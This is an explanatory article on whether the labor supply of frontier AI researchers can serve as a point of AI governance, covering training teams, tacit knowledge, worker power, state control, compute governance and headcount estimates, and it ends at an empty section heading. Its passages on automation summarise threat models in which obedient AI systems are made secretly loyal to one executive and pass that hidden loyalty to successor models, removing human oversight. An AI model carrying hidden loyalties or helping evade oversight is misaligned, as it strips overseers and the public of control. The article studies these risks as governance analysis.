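# The labor supply of frontier AI researchers as a point of governance

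## What it means to govern AI through its researchers

Governing AI through its researchers means influencing the development of advanced AI systems through the people who build them. A government, an employer or the researchers themselves might change how many people do this work, whom they work for, or what they will agree to build. The labor supply of researchers would then be a point of governance, which is an input or stage of development where rules or pressure can change what companies build or how fast they build it. Computer chips are a more familiar candidate for a point of governance.

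A frontier AI company trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Its frontier researchers are the scientists and engineers whose work advances that capability, whatever their job titles. They are only part of the staff. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Tülu 3, writes in *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, published on Interconnects, that modeling research does not account for most of the headcount at the leading companies.

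### How companies build a frontier model

The leading companies keep the structure of their training teams secret, so the fullest public accounts come from developers who publish nearly everything. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documents six language models. The largest has about 375 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output. The team ranks it among the strongest open models on many tasks, but says it lags in expert-level science. Frontier companies have more money and chips, but they train their models in broadly the same stages.

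Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. A training program feeds the model text, code and mathematics, and repeatedly adjusts its parameters to make it better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. The K2 team used 15.1 trillion tokens for its largest model. A run of that size is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so the team made the main choices beforehand, using small experiments to decide how large each adjustment should be and to predict which data mixture would score best at full scale.

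Pretraining needs people to collect and clean data and to design the model and the experiments. It also needs a lot of engineering, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advertised a pretraining job titled *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)*, whose duties include dealing with hardware errors and networking faults and designing experiments. Anthropic wants candidates whose ideal job is about half research and half engineering, and it warns them of evening and weekend work during launches.

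Later training turns a general predictor of text into something useful. The K2 team first continued pretraining on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, including long documents and records of AI systems carrying out tasks. In post-training, the team trained copies of the model in five areas, including web search and scientific reasoning. Each copy acted in a simulated environment, a grading program scored the outcome, and the training procedure made successful behavior more likely. The team then merged the copies into one model and trained it on worked examples to close the remaining gaps. People at this stage write tasks, build the environments and design the grading. The team credits 30 core contributors for post-training data and 11 for pretraining data.

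Alongside all of this, evaluation staff build and run tests to see whether a change helped or did damage, and the results shape the next round of data and training. Infrastructure staff write the software that every other group depends on. These groups overlap heavily. The core list in *K2-Horizon* has fewer than 80 names, and one person appears in six of its ten workstreams.

Authority over the result can rest with very few people. In the project behind *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for post-training, one manager reassigned people and computing power as bottlenecks shifted, and four people made the major technical decisions together. Lambert, drawing partly on private conversations with leaders at frontier companies, similarly reports that core modeling teams there stay small while the companies grow. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, introduced Anthropic's head of training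 in May 2024 as the manager of a team of over 40, which gives a sense of scale, though the figure is old for this industry.

### Labor supply, tacit knowledge and replaceability

Labor supply means how many people have the skill to do the work and on what terms they are willing to do it. Numbers, skill and willingness can each change independently. Any count of frontier researchers depends on how one defines frontier work.

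Skill is hard to judge from credentials. Anthropic tells applicants in *Shape how AI meets the world* that about half of its technical staff had no prior machine learning experience, and that about half have PhDs. Technical staff includes more than frontier researchers, and Anthropic has reason to sound welcoming when recruiting. Still, the first figure suggests that far more people could learn this work than now hold a degree in it.

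Researchers' willingness to work on a project can change much faster than their numbers or skill, because training a scientist takes years and deciding to stop can take an afternoon. A researcher who has every relevant skill but won't work on a given project adds nothing to the labor supply for that project, though they remain available for others.

Part of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and pass on mainly by working together rather than through documents. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, quoting Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, defines explicit knowledge, by contrast, as information that people can put into words or symbols and can therefore store and copy. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the historical record and weapons designers' recollections to argue that bomb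 design depends on tacit knowledge. They reasoned that if design work stopped and no new generation learned it from the old, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented, and anyone who wanted them back would have to reinvent part of the craft.

The physicists of the Manhattan Project underestimated how much engineering the bomb would require. In The Independent, the two scholars retell how Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on those engineering problems.

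There are signs of the same thing in AI, though the evidence is thinner. In a job advertisement, Anthropic asks its pretraining engineers to write down their systems, debugging methods and lessons learned, and also promises them institutional knowledge that will grow in ways that "can't be easily transferred". Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) makes the related point that constant job moves harm research programs, which depend on trust and on teams that stay together. But AI differs from bomb-making in that much of the work product is software, and a copied program runs just as the original did. The K2 team released 17 code repositories, 380 saved versions of its models and the logs of its training runs. The knowledge that stays tacit after such a release is probably judgment about which experiments are worth the computing power, or whether a strange reading halfway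 through a run is a fault or harmless.

Replaceability is how quickly and how fully an employer can make up for a researcher who leaves. The employer can hire from a rival, train a newcomer, spread the work among colleagues or, increasingly, hand some of it to AI systems. How well these options work depends on the job. In Interconnects, Lambert describes teams for data collection and for building evaluations as very easy to enlarge, whereas enlarging the group that makes the final decisions on architecture and data "seems impossible". He was writing about growth, not departures, but an employer that cannot find more people for a role will probably also struggle to replace someone who leaves it.

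How hard a departing researcher is to replace also depends on how much their team has published. Tülu 3 had more than 20 authors and took from mid-July to late November 2024. Lambert estimates that two to four focused engineers could apply its methods afterwards, and that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. These are one practitioner's estimates, from a post-training project well below the scale of the largest companies, but they imply that a researcher is hardest to replace while working on something nobody has written down yet.

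### What such governance could aim at

People who want to govern AI through the supply of researchers have different goals. Some want to slow development. Others want to change what companies build, for instance by moving effort from weapons to medicine or from capability to safety. Others, especially governments, care about who may build advanced AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses the term "allocation" for a similar set of goals, meaning influence over which AI systems get built, when and by whom.

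A measure that serves one of these aims may do nothing for another or even work against it. A researcher who leaves a company for its rival may delay the old employer and speed up the new one, with little effect on the pace of the field. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a US defense contract, after its employees protested, which changed what one company built but may not have slowed AI at all. A country that recruits foreign researchers changes who builds advanced systems and may well speed up their development. Slowing the whole field is the most demanding aim, because it fails if others carry on as before. Sastry and colleagues make this point about companies and countries that pause alone, and it applies equally to individuals.

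Four means come up repeatedly:

- Refusal is declining a task, striking or resigning in order to stop or change a project.
- Pay, including shares that employees come to own over several years, affects which employer and which kind of work researchers choose.
- Licensing would make permission from a public or professional body a condition of doing frontier work.
- Immigration rules determine who may enter a country to do the work and, in some places, who may leave.

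### A test borrowed from computing power

Sastry and colleagues ask what makes an input to AI a good target for policy. They name computing power, data and algorithms as the technical inputs, and say that people supply the expertise to combine them. They favor computing power partly because it is important to frontier models, and partly because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable and few suppliers produce it. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Wiblin and Harris (2023) summarize the view of Heim, one of the paper's lead authors, that data and algorithms are stored on hard drives and easy to copy, while an advanced chip is a physical object that several people cannot use at once.

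Outsiders can usually find a large AI data center because it can cover several football fields and draw as much power as tens of thousands of homes. For researchers, detectability would mean that an outside body could learn who does frontier work and on which projects. Papers, contributor lists and professional profiles disclose some names. But knowing a researcher's employer does not reveal the project, just as finding a data center does not reveal what its chips are computing.

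Chips are excludable, because whoever holds one can unplug it or cut off a remote customer. The equivalent for a researcher would be a dismissal, a withdrawn permit or a refused visa. A researcher's working hours are like a chip's, because two employers cannot use the same hour. But knowledge is more like data, because researchers can teach what they know to any number of colleagues and still have it themselves. Barring one researcher from a laboratory therefore does not remove the knowledge they have already passed on.

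*Quantifiability.* Regulators can count chips and measure their speed in operations per second. A 2023 US executive order, since repealed, required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A comparable rule for labor would need a unit of research ability, or at least a defensible headcount. Sastry and colleagues consider citation counts and similar scores, but object that these vary by field and favor older researchers. A headcount would give the person who leads a training run the same weight as someone who helped with one dataset.

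*Concentrated supply.* According to the same paper, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it relies on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. Establishing a new supplier takes many years and billions of dollars. The equivalent facts for researchers would be how few employers, universities or countries they pass through, and how long it takes to train replacements when some leave.

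Sastry and colleagues label talent a "secondary input" and rate it low for quantifiability and medium for the other three properties, while computing power rates high on all four. These rough, one-word ratings date from February 2024 and don't distinguish the people who make the final decisions on a training run from the many who could learn to clean data.

A low score alone would not make researchers irrelevant, because control over chips weakens as methods improve. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight months. Researchers find those improvements, now with help from AI systems. Sastry and colleagues point out that the inventors of the Transformer, the design underlying most current language models, contributed a new idea while using amounts of data and computing power similar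 to those already available.

The test was designed for objects, so it needs two additions. The first is that people can choose. A chip does the same calculations for whoever controls it, but a researcher can refuse, work slowly, argue, warn the public or move abroad. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that talent can be "a means of governance even if it's not the best target". Researchers who share an outside authority's aims may enforce a limit that no inspector could, while those who reject its aims may look for ways around the limit. Compelling researchers also works less well than gaining their consent, because their work depends on judgment.

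Governing researchers also affects their rights. Sastry and colleagues include among their options a registry in which sellers report each transfer of advanced chips. A similar registry of researchers would record where named individuals live and work, and barring someone from the field could take away their livelihood. Sastry and colleagues accept that privacy and the freedoms of association and thought rightly limit the governance of talent. They list exceptions that they call sometimes contentious, namely subsidies for research and education and decisions on student and work visas.

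## Four views on how much control the researchers offer

Some writers think researchers offer real leverage over AI development but disagree about who should use it. Others doubt that the leverage amounts to much. Most of their arguments support one of four positions:

- Worker power: researchers have enough bargaining power to change what their employers build, and should use it.
- State control: a few researchers carry knowledge of national importance, so governments should have a say in who does the work and where.
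- Chips over people: people are a poor target for control, so governments should concentrate on computing power.
- Expiring leverage: researchers have real power today but will lose it as AI systems take over research.

Some people hold more than one of these views. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, the journalist Garrison Lovely urges researchers to use their power and warns that they may soon lose it.

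### Worker power

The case has four premises:

1. Frontier AI companies depend on a small group of people whom they cannot quickly replace.
2. An employer that cannot replace its workers has to bargain with them.
3. Researchers see the risks of their work earlier than legislators do and can act on them sooner.
4. Researchers have weaker reasons than executives to put the company's value first.

If all four are true, anyone who wants safer AI should pay more attention to the people who build it and help them gain a formal say.

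Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues mainly from scarcity. The author writes that thousands of people could do most of the jobs at an ordinary technology company, whereas an accomplished technologist once told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art AI model. The author accepts that this number has grown, but maintains that very few people can advance the frontier and that companies can't quickly recruit more, because recruits may need doctorates, which take years to earn. Anthropic's statement that only about half of its technical staff have PhDs counts against the point about doctorates.

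High pay is usually cited as evidence that these researchers are scarce. The Brookings author put packages for standout researchers at $5 million a year or more, and the reporter Maria Curi (2026) writes in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition in 2025 drove the highest packages into the hundreds of millions. This pay shows how badly companies want particular people. It is weaker evidence that development would stall without those people, because a company in a close race will pay a great deal for a small advantage over its rivals.

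In *Activism by the AI Community*, Haydn Belfield (2020) explains how AI researchers' scarcity gives them power. In labor economics, a side has more bargaining power the more harm it can do by refusing to agree and the less it would suffer itself. AI researchers can do a lot of harm by stopping work, because their employers' products need constant maintenance and a skeleton crew cannot keep the work going. Many also have savings and could find similar jobs elsewhere, so a dispute would harm them less. However, the structure of bargaining favored employers, because few technology workers belonged to unions and nondisclosure agreements discouraged many from speaking out even after they had left.

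Belfield thought the advantage might not last. Governments were paying for more doctorates, which would weaken employees' position unless demand grew as fast as supply. He also thought a larger workforce might be less cohesive, because its members would not have spent years at the same small conferences.

Researchers can persuade as well as threaten. Belfield describes them as an epistemic community, a network of experts whose recognized knowledge gives them authority on policy. Nuclear scientists and strategists played this role in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Such groups have the most influence early, while a problem is still uncertain, and when their members agree.

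In an appendix, Belfield treats employees as veto players, meaning people whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. He suggests that the US government and technology executives thought they were the only two parties negotiating over military AI, and were unprepared for employees to be a third. A veto protects the status quo, so it helps researchers who want to keep their employer out of weapons work. It is less useful to researchers who want to slow the training of more capable models, because they are trying to change the status quo, although each new training run needs their labor.

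On speed, the Brookings author argues that researchers know which fixes would help and which would backfire, and that even fairly new hires can affect how a company tests its models. Legislation takes longer, and a government may not want to legislate at all. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) draws on theories of international political economy, which hold that states often gain more from relying on powerful companies than from constraining them. Reis concludes that regulation alone won't be enough and that reformers should pay more attention to the workers who develop AI. This is a position paper that argues from theory, so it doesn't show how much those workers can achieve.

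The premise about motives is the weakest. According to the Brookings author, researchers hear more criticism than executives do, have less ego at stake and less incentive to maximize the share price whatever the consequences. But frontier researchers often own shares too. Axios reports that some wanted equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before a public offering. One of its sources said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was concerned about recruits who came for the money rather than the mission.

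By October 2026 there were signs that employees were influencing company policy. Employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. It is unclear how much they contributed to that change. A company spokesperson credited internal debate but said that the speed of technical progress ultimately drove the company's positions, and Curi's sources say that executives were also adapting to a political backlash. Curi adds that any deal the companies make with the government or with each other will also have to satisfy their top scientists.

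The Brookings author concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, that executives control the training budgets, and that other people, often with similar ideas, replace those who resign. The author therefore proposes collective remedies. Employees could elect a board representative, form works councils to advise executives, and agree on shared approaches across companies. These measures would probably steer companies more than slow them. The author even suggests that firms that share power well can build faster, which may reassure employers but is a drawback for anyone who wants slower development.

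### Cooperation as a check on leaders

Worker power also draws on an argument that applies to any large project. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize a state, points out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers. Any of these people might refuse, stall or tell outsiders, so leaders have to consider which orders enough people will carry out. Today, an AI company executive who wanted to give a model a hidden loyalty to one person would need engineers to train it and keep quiet.

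A leader who needs fewer people for a secret project runs less risk of exposure. Suppose that each member has a 5 percent chance of exposing the project, independently of the others. The chance of it staying secret is then 77 percent with five members but only about 5 percent with 60. These figures are only an illustration, since real colleagues influence each other and leaders pick people they trust.

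This check doesn't require a union or a campaign. It can work because leaders expect refusal and never give the order. But it protects mainly against things that many of the staff would find abhorrent, and even then, dictators have often obtained the cooperation they needed. It offers less protection against ordinary work on more capable models, which most frontier researchers joined their companies to do. Lovely thinks AI workers have a lot of influence over whether their employers sign a Pentagon contract, but doesn't expect them to turn the companies away from their main goal, which Lovely describes as making human workers obsolete.

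### State control

Supporters of state control also start from the scarcity of frontier researchers. If a few people carry knowledge that affects a country's security and economy, their choice of employer affects everyone else in the country, but neither they nor their employers have to take those effects into account. Governments already restrict exports, screen foreign investment and vet people who handle secrets, so supporters argue that governments should also have a say in who does frontier research and who may take it abroad.

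The argument is strongest for tacit knowledge. Customs officers can inspect a shipment of chips, but not the know-how a researcher takes abroad. Once researchers publish an idea, anyone can copy it, so a government that wants to control it has to act while only a few people have it.

China has gone further than Western governments by restricting the travel of staff at private AI companies. Alexander Yen, a doctoral candidate in international relations at Oxford, interprets the restrictions as a sign that Beijing is beginning to govern elite scientists and engineers the way it governs other strategic assets (*Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, Australian Institute of International Affairs).

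Yen does not want democracies to copy this, because the freedom to come and go helped make the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia scientific centers. But Yen worries that open countries can lose their researchers while China keeps its own. Yen would start with better funding and fewer obstacles to movement, so that researchers want to stay. A more controversial proposal is based on reciprocity, since access to elite mentors, computing power and frontier models makes researchers more skilled. Yen argues that where the public has paid for training, it may reasonably ask for something in return, such as a cooling-off period, a repayment clause or reports on later employment. Yen also says that before granting access, institutions should consider the risk that someone will leave, but without discriminating on ethnicity or nationality.

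A government could also use the same powers for safety. Wiblin and Harris describe a proposal under which frontier projects would need a license to use the supercomputers they depend on, and compare it to the safety rules for airlines and chemical manufacturers. Licensing researchers would extend that idea from organizations to individuals.

Yen knows of no publicly reported, high-profile move by a researcher from a Western AI company to a Chinese one, so the loss to China that state control would prevent is still mostly a prediction. Yen also wants Australia and its allies to have stronger AI industries. Keeping researchers at home and productive may speed up AI development, so someone who wants a slowdown could support the same legal powers and be disappointed by how governments use them.

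### Chips over people

The opposing view is that attempts to control researchers mostly fail, whoever makes them. Knowledge spreads, and restrictions send researchers to rivals. Companies replace the people who leave, and the most careful people leave first. On this view, governments should start with computing power because it is easier to control.

Sastry and colleagues call the spread of knowledge "the copy problem". People can easily keep sharing a paper after its publisher takes it down. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Much of a researcher's work ends up in a form others can copy, so an employer keeps much of it after the researcher leaves.

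Companies can be replaced, as individual researchers can. Lovely notes that Palantir took over Project Maven after Google gave it up, but responds that employees of rival companies also have leverage and that an example set at one company can influence others. This response depends on researchers at several companies sharing the same objections.

On the adverse selection view, the people most likely to quit over the dangers of AI are the ones the public would most like to keep inside the companies. The term comes from insurance, where the people most eager to buy a policy are often the ones most likely to claim. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, 20 of whom take the risks very seriously. Ten of those 20 resign in protest, and the company replaces them with ten equally skilled people, only one of whom is as concerned. The company works about as fast as before, but the number of concerned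 researchers has fallen from 20 to 11.

The result depends on several assumptions. If replacements take longer to find or are less able, the resignations do delay the work. Those who leave can speak more freely and may persuade the public or a legislature. Those who stay may speed up the work they are worried about. Adverse selection applies much more to resignation than to a strike, because strikers intend to return and the company's staff changes only if it fires them.

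The departure of careful researchers matters little unless they also have some influence. *Should I work at a frontier AI lab?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that a newcomer could do much good by waiting inside a company to sound an alarm. It expects companies to reserve key information for senior staff and to tighten access as the stakes rise. It also points out that people concerned about safety founded most of these companies, so early concern doesn't determine how a company will behave. Although the post advises engineers who are thinking of joining, its reasoning suggests that adverse selection matters most for senior researchers, who have the access that newcomers lack.

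*Movement to rivals.* Critics of state control can also draw on Yen's article. Song-Chun Zhu left the University of California, Los Angeles, for China in 2020. In the United States his ideas were marginal and his identity had become a source of suspicion, while Beijing offered him a lavishly funded institute. Charles Lieber, a Harvard scientist whom a US court sentenced for concealing links to a Chinese recruitment program, is now rebuilding a research program in Shenzhen. Neither case isolates the effect of suspicion or punishment, because China also offered both scientists generous resources. Sastry and colleagues raise a related worry that rules restricting access to information may hold back domestic and law-abiding researchers without deterring foreigners or lawbreakers.

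*The comparison with chips.* In the 2023 interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Lennart Heim estimated that fewer than 100 actors in the world, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months at a time. Most leading AI developers were cloud computing providers or worked with one, so a regulator could reach them through a few suppliers. The count is old, but it explains why a regulator would rather deal with a few data centers than with many people.

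Even so, Heim said computing power was not enough as a governance tool on its own. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, worried that better algorithms would let people do on a home computer what once took a supercomputer, perhaps within a decade or two.

### Expiring leverage

The last view is that researchers have leverage now but may lose it. Companies currently need them to build better models, but are trying to automate AI research. If they succeed, they will be able to buy more chips instead of hiring people, and will have little reason to give in to a threat to stop work. On this view, researchers should use their leverage now to obtain protections that will last after it has gone.

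Lovely made roughly this argument in May 2026, adding that other workers would lose their leverage after the researchers did. More people were saying at the time that full automation might arrive within the year, though Lovely expected it to take longer. Axios reports that some researchers also think their expertise will command a premium only for a limited period. CSET's workshop report *When AI Builds AI* found that frontier AI companies were already using AI to speed up their own research, and were using it more as models improved.

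Automation would also remove the check that comes from needing many people's cooperation. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that it could gradually reduce human involvement and oversight without anyone intending it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that needing fewer human researchers could leave fewer people in control of AI development. Forethought describes the extreme case, in which a chief executive replaces employees with obedient AI systems and tells those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation then does the same to its successors. No human engineer is in a position to object, so the executive no longer needs the silence of the 60 people in the earlier illustration.

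*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) extends the concern to whole societies. An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems improve AI. The paper argues that companies, states and branches of government can restrain one another only as long as none is far ahead of the rest in planning and acting. But it adds that the spread of the technology to many actors could preserve some of those checks.

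The decline in leverage need not be steady, and a few researchers might briefly gain influence even as the group loses it. If AI systems did nine tenths of the research and a few people did the rest, a refusal by those few could hold up more work than a refusal by the same number of people would today. But their employer would also have fewer people to satisfy, and could choose them for loyalty.

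Predictions that researchers will lose influence can also be premature. Belfield wrote in 2020 that the AI community's opportunity to exert influence might be shrinking as the subject became less new and more political, and expected the supply of talent to grow. Six years later, Curi described top researchers as nearly as influential as their chief executives in setting the terms of the safety debate. But Belfield's reasons did not include automation, which affects how much companies need people at all, so the researchers' continued influence since 2020 is only weak evidence that they will keep it.

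Because researchers' leverage is temporary, they should ask for protections that can outlast it. A promise backed only by their ability to quit will weaken as that leverage does, while a law or an outside audit may last longer. Forethought recommends audits for secret loyalties and wants several independent parties to share access to the most capable systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises the possibility of policymakers requiring a minimum level of human involvement in AI research. That rule would directly preserve some of the check that researchers provide, but it would make the work slower or more expensive.

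### The objection from legitimacy

One objection is that researchers should not set AI policy by threatening to withhold their labor, even if they have the influence to do so and their judgment is good. Decisions about advanced AI affect everyone, and in a democracy they belong to people whom voters can remove. Frontier researchers are few, often very well paid, and unelected. The objection applies whatever their cause, because they could use the same leverage to block a safety law.

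Curi reports that AI companies frustrated policymakers in Washington by opposing regulation at some points and supporting it at others. One source close to the administration said researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy, while a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

The usual reply is that executives are unelected too, so if researchers defer to their employer, the decision passes to executives and investors, not to voters. Lovely adds that executives will do whatever they think maximizes shareholder value, or eventually lose their jobs. Giving researchers a say at least brings in people with other concerns.

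This argument works well as an answer to executives, but it does not help when researchers oppose an elected government, as in some disputes over military contracts. There they need to argue instead that a person may refuse to do work they think is wrong, even if the state is entitled to want it done. Few people would deny an individual that freedom. But when a company cannot replace the people who refuse, their separate refusals can have the same effect as a veto over public policy.

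Researchers can avoid part of the objection by asking for public decisions instead of deciding themselves. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They used their standing as insiders to ask for a public means of slowing development, and left open when to use it.

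*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that no single organization controls the whole chain from model to use, and favors a polycentric arrangement, in which several partly independent bodies each have some power and watch one another. Legislatures, for example, control the budgets of public programs that use frontier AI. Researchers could be one check among several, and their lack of a mandate would matter less as long as other bodies could still act without them. Legitimacy is also a concern with state control, because a government's authority over researchers is only as legitimate as the government itself. One of Forethought's main worries is a head of state who uses loyal AI systems to escape legal limits.

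### Where the views part on the facts

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much power a government should have over a scientist's career. Much of the rest turns on four questions of fact:

- How concentrated is the ability to do frontier work? If a few hundred people have it and newcomers need years to learn it, both worker power and state control become more credible. If many thousands could learn it within months, a departure or a ban will achieve much less.
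- How far does progress still depend on people? Researchers have little to bargain with if computing power and AI systems can do most of what they do. The speed of any change determines how long they have to act.
- Do researchers act together? A joint refusal across several companies might slow the field, whereas scattered resignations may only fill the companies with less careful people.
- Do restrictions reduce research or move it? A license requirement, a visa refusal or an exit ban could lower the total amount of frontier work, or could shift the same work to another employer or country.

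## How many frontier researchers there are and where they work

Estimates of the number of frontier researchers range from about a hundred to many thousands, mainly because people define the group differently. Few people could direct the training of a frontier model from start to finish. Many more contribute to one, and hundreds of thousands publish AI research or patent AI inventions. The number matters for governance because organizing a strike or licensing scheme for 100 people is very different from organizing one for 10,000.

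### Informal estimates

The Brookings commentary's estimate of about 100 people is secondhand and undated. Anyone making such an estimate can count only the people they have heard of, which probably leaves out most staff at Chinese companies. The estimate also rests on the assumption that one person can know how to make a frontier model, although companies divide the work among many specialties. Someone who could not direct a whole training run may still be the only person who understands an essential part of it.

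The count is much smaller for a single specialty. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggests that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people at most. This is a columnist's rough estimate, and it covers only some of the people whose refusal could matter.

### Company headcounts

Figures for total staff are better supported, but they include recruiters, lawyers and sales staff. Anthropic disclosed its headcount in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), the company had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, up from about 940 at the end of 2024. Even counting all its staff, Anthropic is small relative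 to its revenue. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) compares its $6.6 million of revenue per employee with $7.2 million at the chipmaker Nvidia.

Figures for the other companies are older or vaguer. The Information reported 770 employees at OpenAI in late 2023, when Anthropic had 300. By 2025 both had thousands of full-time staff but still far fewer than Google DeepMind, according to the *New AI Companies Data Hub* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI cautions that a staff count in the press may be months old when it appears, which matters for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, put Anthropic's staff at around 3,000 in a profile last updated in May 2026.

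Comparing companies introduces further errors. OpenAI's total includes many support staff whose counterparts at Google work outside Google DeepMind, as Epoch AI's *AI companies* explains. Some Google employees who work on AI are also outside that division. Companies also differ in how much work they give to contractors. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that market research firms often report higher headcounts than journalists do, for reasons the firms don't explain. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has cautioned against the higher numbers for that company.

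The biggest problem is that much of the recent growth is unrelated to research. Epoch AI analyzed job advertisements and found that sales-related work had risen to 31 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 28 percent at OpenAI. If Anthropic's staff had the same mix as its advertisements, about 3,700 people would work outside sales, including finance staff and product engineers. The real mix could be quite different, because advertisements describe the people a company wants to hire, and a new team may advertise more jobs than an established one.

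Headcounts put an upper limit on the number of long-serving staff. No more than 940 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, or 18 percent, can have worked there continuously since the end of 2024, and the true share must be lower because some of the 940 will have left. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that the median employee has been there for roughly nine months. Anthropic kept releasing new models throughout this period, so either newcomers to frontier work become productive within months, or a core of well under 940 people does most of the work that is hard to replace. Total headcount does not show which is true.

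### Contributor lists

The contributor list in a model's technical report comes closer to a list of frontier researchers, because it connects people to a particular system. It can also support very different totals. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained a model to reason through problems step by step. The paper has roughly 200 authors, and DeepSeek names 18 of them as core contributors:

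18 ÷ 200 = 0.09, or 9 percent.

About 200 people built DeepSeek's model, counting all contributors, or 18, counting only the core team. Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models credits more than 3,000 people. If 9 percent of them were core contributors, as at DeepSeek, the core would number about 270, and if 1 percent led a substantial part of the work, there would be about 30 leads. Google's proportions may be very different from DeepSeek's, but these different ways of counting explain how one person can say that thousands of people build frontier models and another can say dozens, without either being wrong.

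The count of 18 core contributors is useful for governance only if the others on the list could not replace them. A contributor who worked beside one of the 18 for a year may have learned enough to take over. The 18 may also have been unable to do their work without a data specialist whom the company credited lower down.

Each company decides whom to credit on a model's contributor list. Some include everyone who helped, even people who spent a week on a test, and others list only the main team. DeepSeek built R1 on top of an earlier model, so R1's 18 core contributors are not necessarily the people who did the pretraining. Adding up the lists for separate tasks can count the same person more than once, as it would for the K2 team. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep the lists vague, because recruiters at rival companies read them.

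Outsiders are also getting less information about the most capable models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training data of several of their largest models. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models released in 2025. A company that keeps its methods secret has little reason to report accurately who devised them.

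### Publications and the move into companies

Counts based on published work are the largest. Stanford HAI uses data from the firm Zeki, which identifies people outside China from their papers, datasets and models. Zeki found 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, and about 523,000 in total across the 21 countries listed. Most of these people are not frontier researchers, though companies could recruit from among them. Their most common fields include healthcare, computer vision and software engineering, and many have probably never worked on a large language model.

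Conference attendance gives a smaller number. The Information reported that thousands of AI researchers went to Seoul in July 2026 for the International Conference on Machine Learning, where young PhDs lined up at OpenAI's booth. Employers have long recruited at these conferences, and economists have now measured how much a published paper helps.

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, followed 150,000 computer science researchers and found a major shift toward top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. Publishing at AI conferences predicted a move to one of these firms more strongly than a move to a university. But people who publish may already be more talented or ambitious, so this pattern does not show that the papers themselves attracted employers. The economists therefore compared researchers whose papers a leading AI conference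 had accepted with similar researchers whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years.

The effect was stronger for men. Women who were students or postdocs were more likely to get a tenure-track university job after a publication. Both men and women published less after joining top firms. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses about 1,000 AI papers a year as a result, and another 2,000 in other areas of computer science.

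Conference authorship becomes a worse measure of frontier researchers as companies hire more of them, because researchers who were easy to count at a university may disappear from the data after starting frontier work. Someone using publications to find the most important researchers would tend to find those who have not yet joined a frontier company, or who joined one that still publishes.

The study ends in 2020, before the boom that followed ChatGPT, and its top firms are not the same group as today's frontier AI companies. More recent data on models suggest that the shift to industry is nearly complete. Stanford HAI attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry, one to academia and most of the rest to collaborations. OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) released 42 of the 95. Epoch AI's staff decide which models count as notable, and they include models well below the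 frontier. Even so, a university researcher who wants to train a frontier model now almost has to join a company, or at least work with one.

Half a million people may have skills relevant to frontier AI research, but only a few organizations can offer them frontier work. A government that wanted to regulate frontier researchers could therefore start with the payrolls of perhaps a dozen companies instead of finding qualified people one by one. Researchers who want to act together also have few workplaces to organize.

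### Where researchers train and where they work

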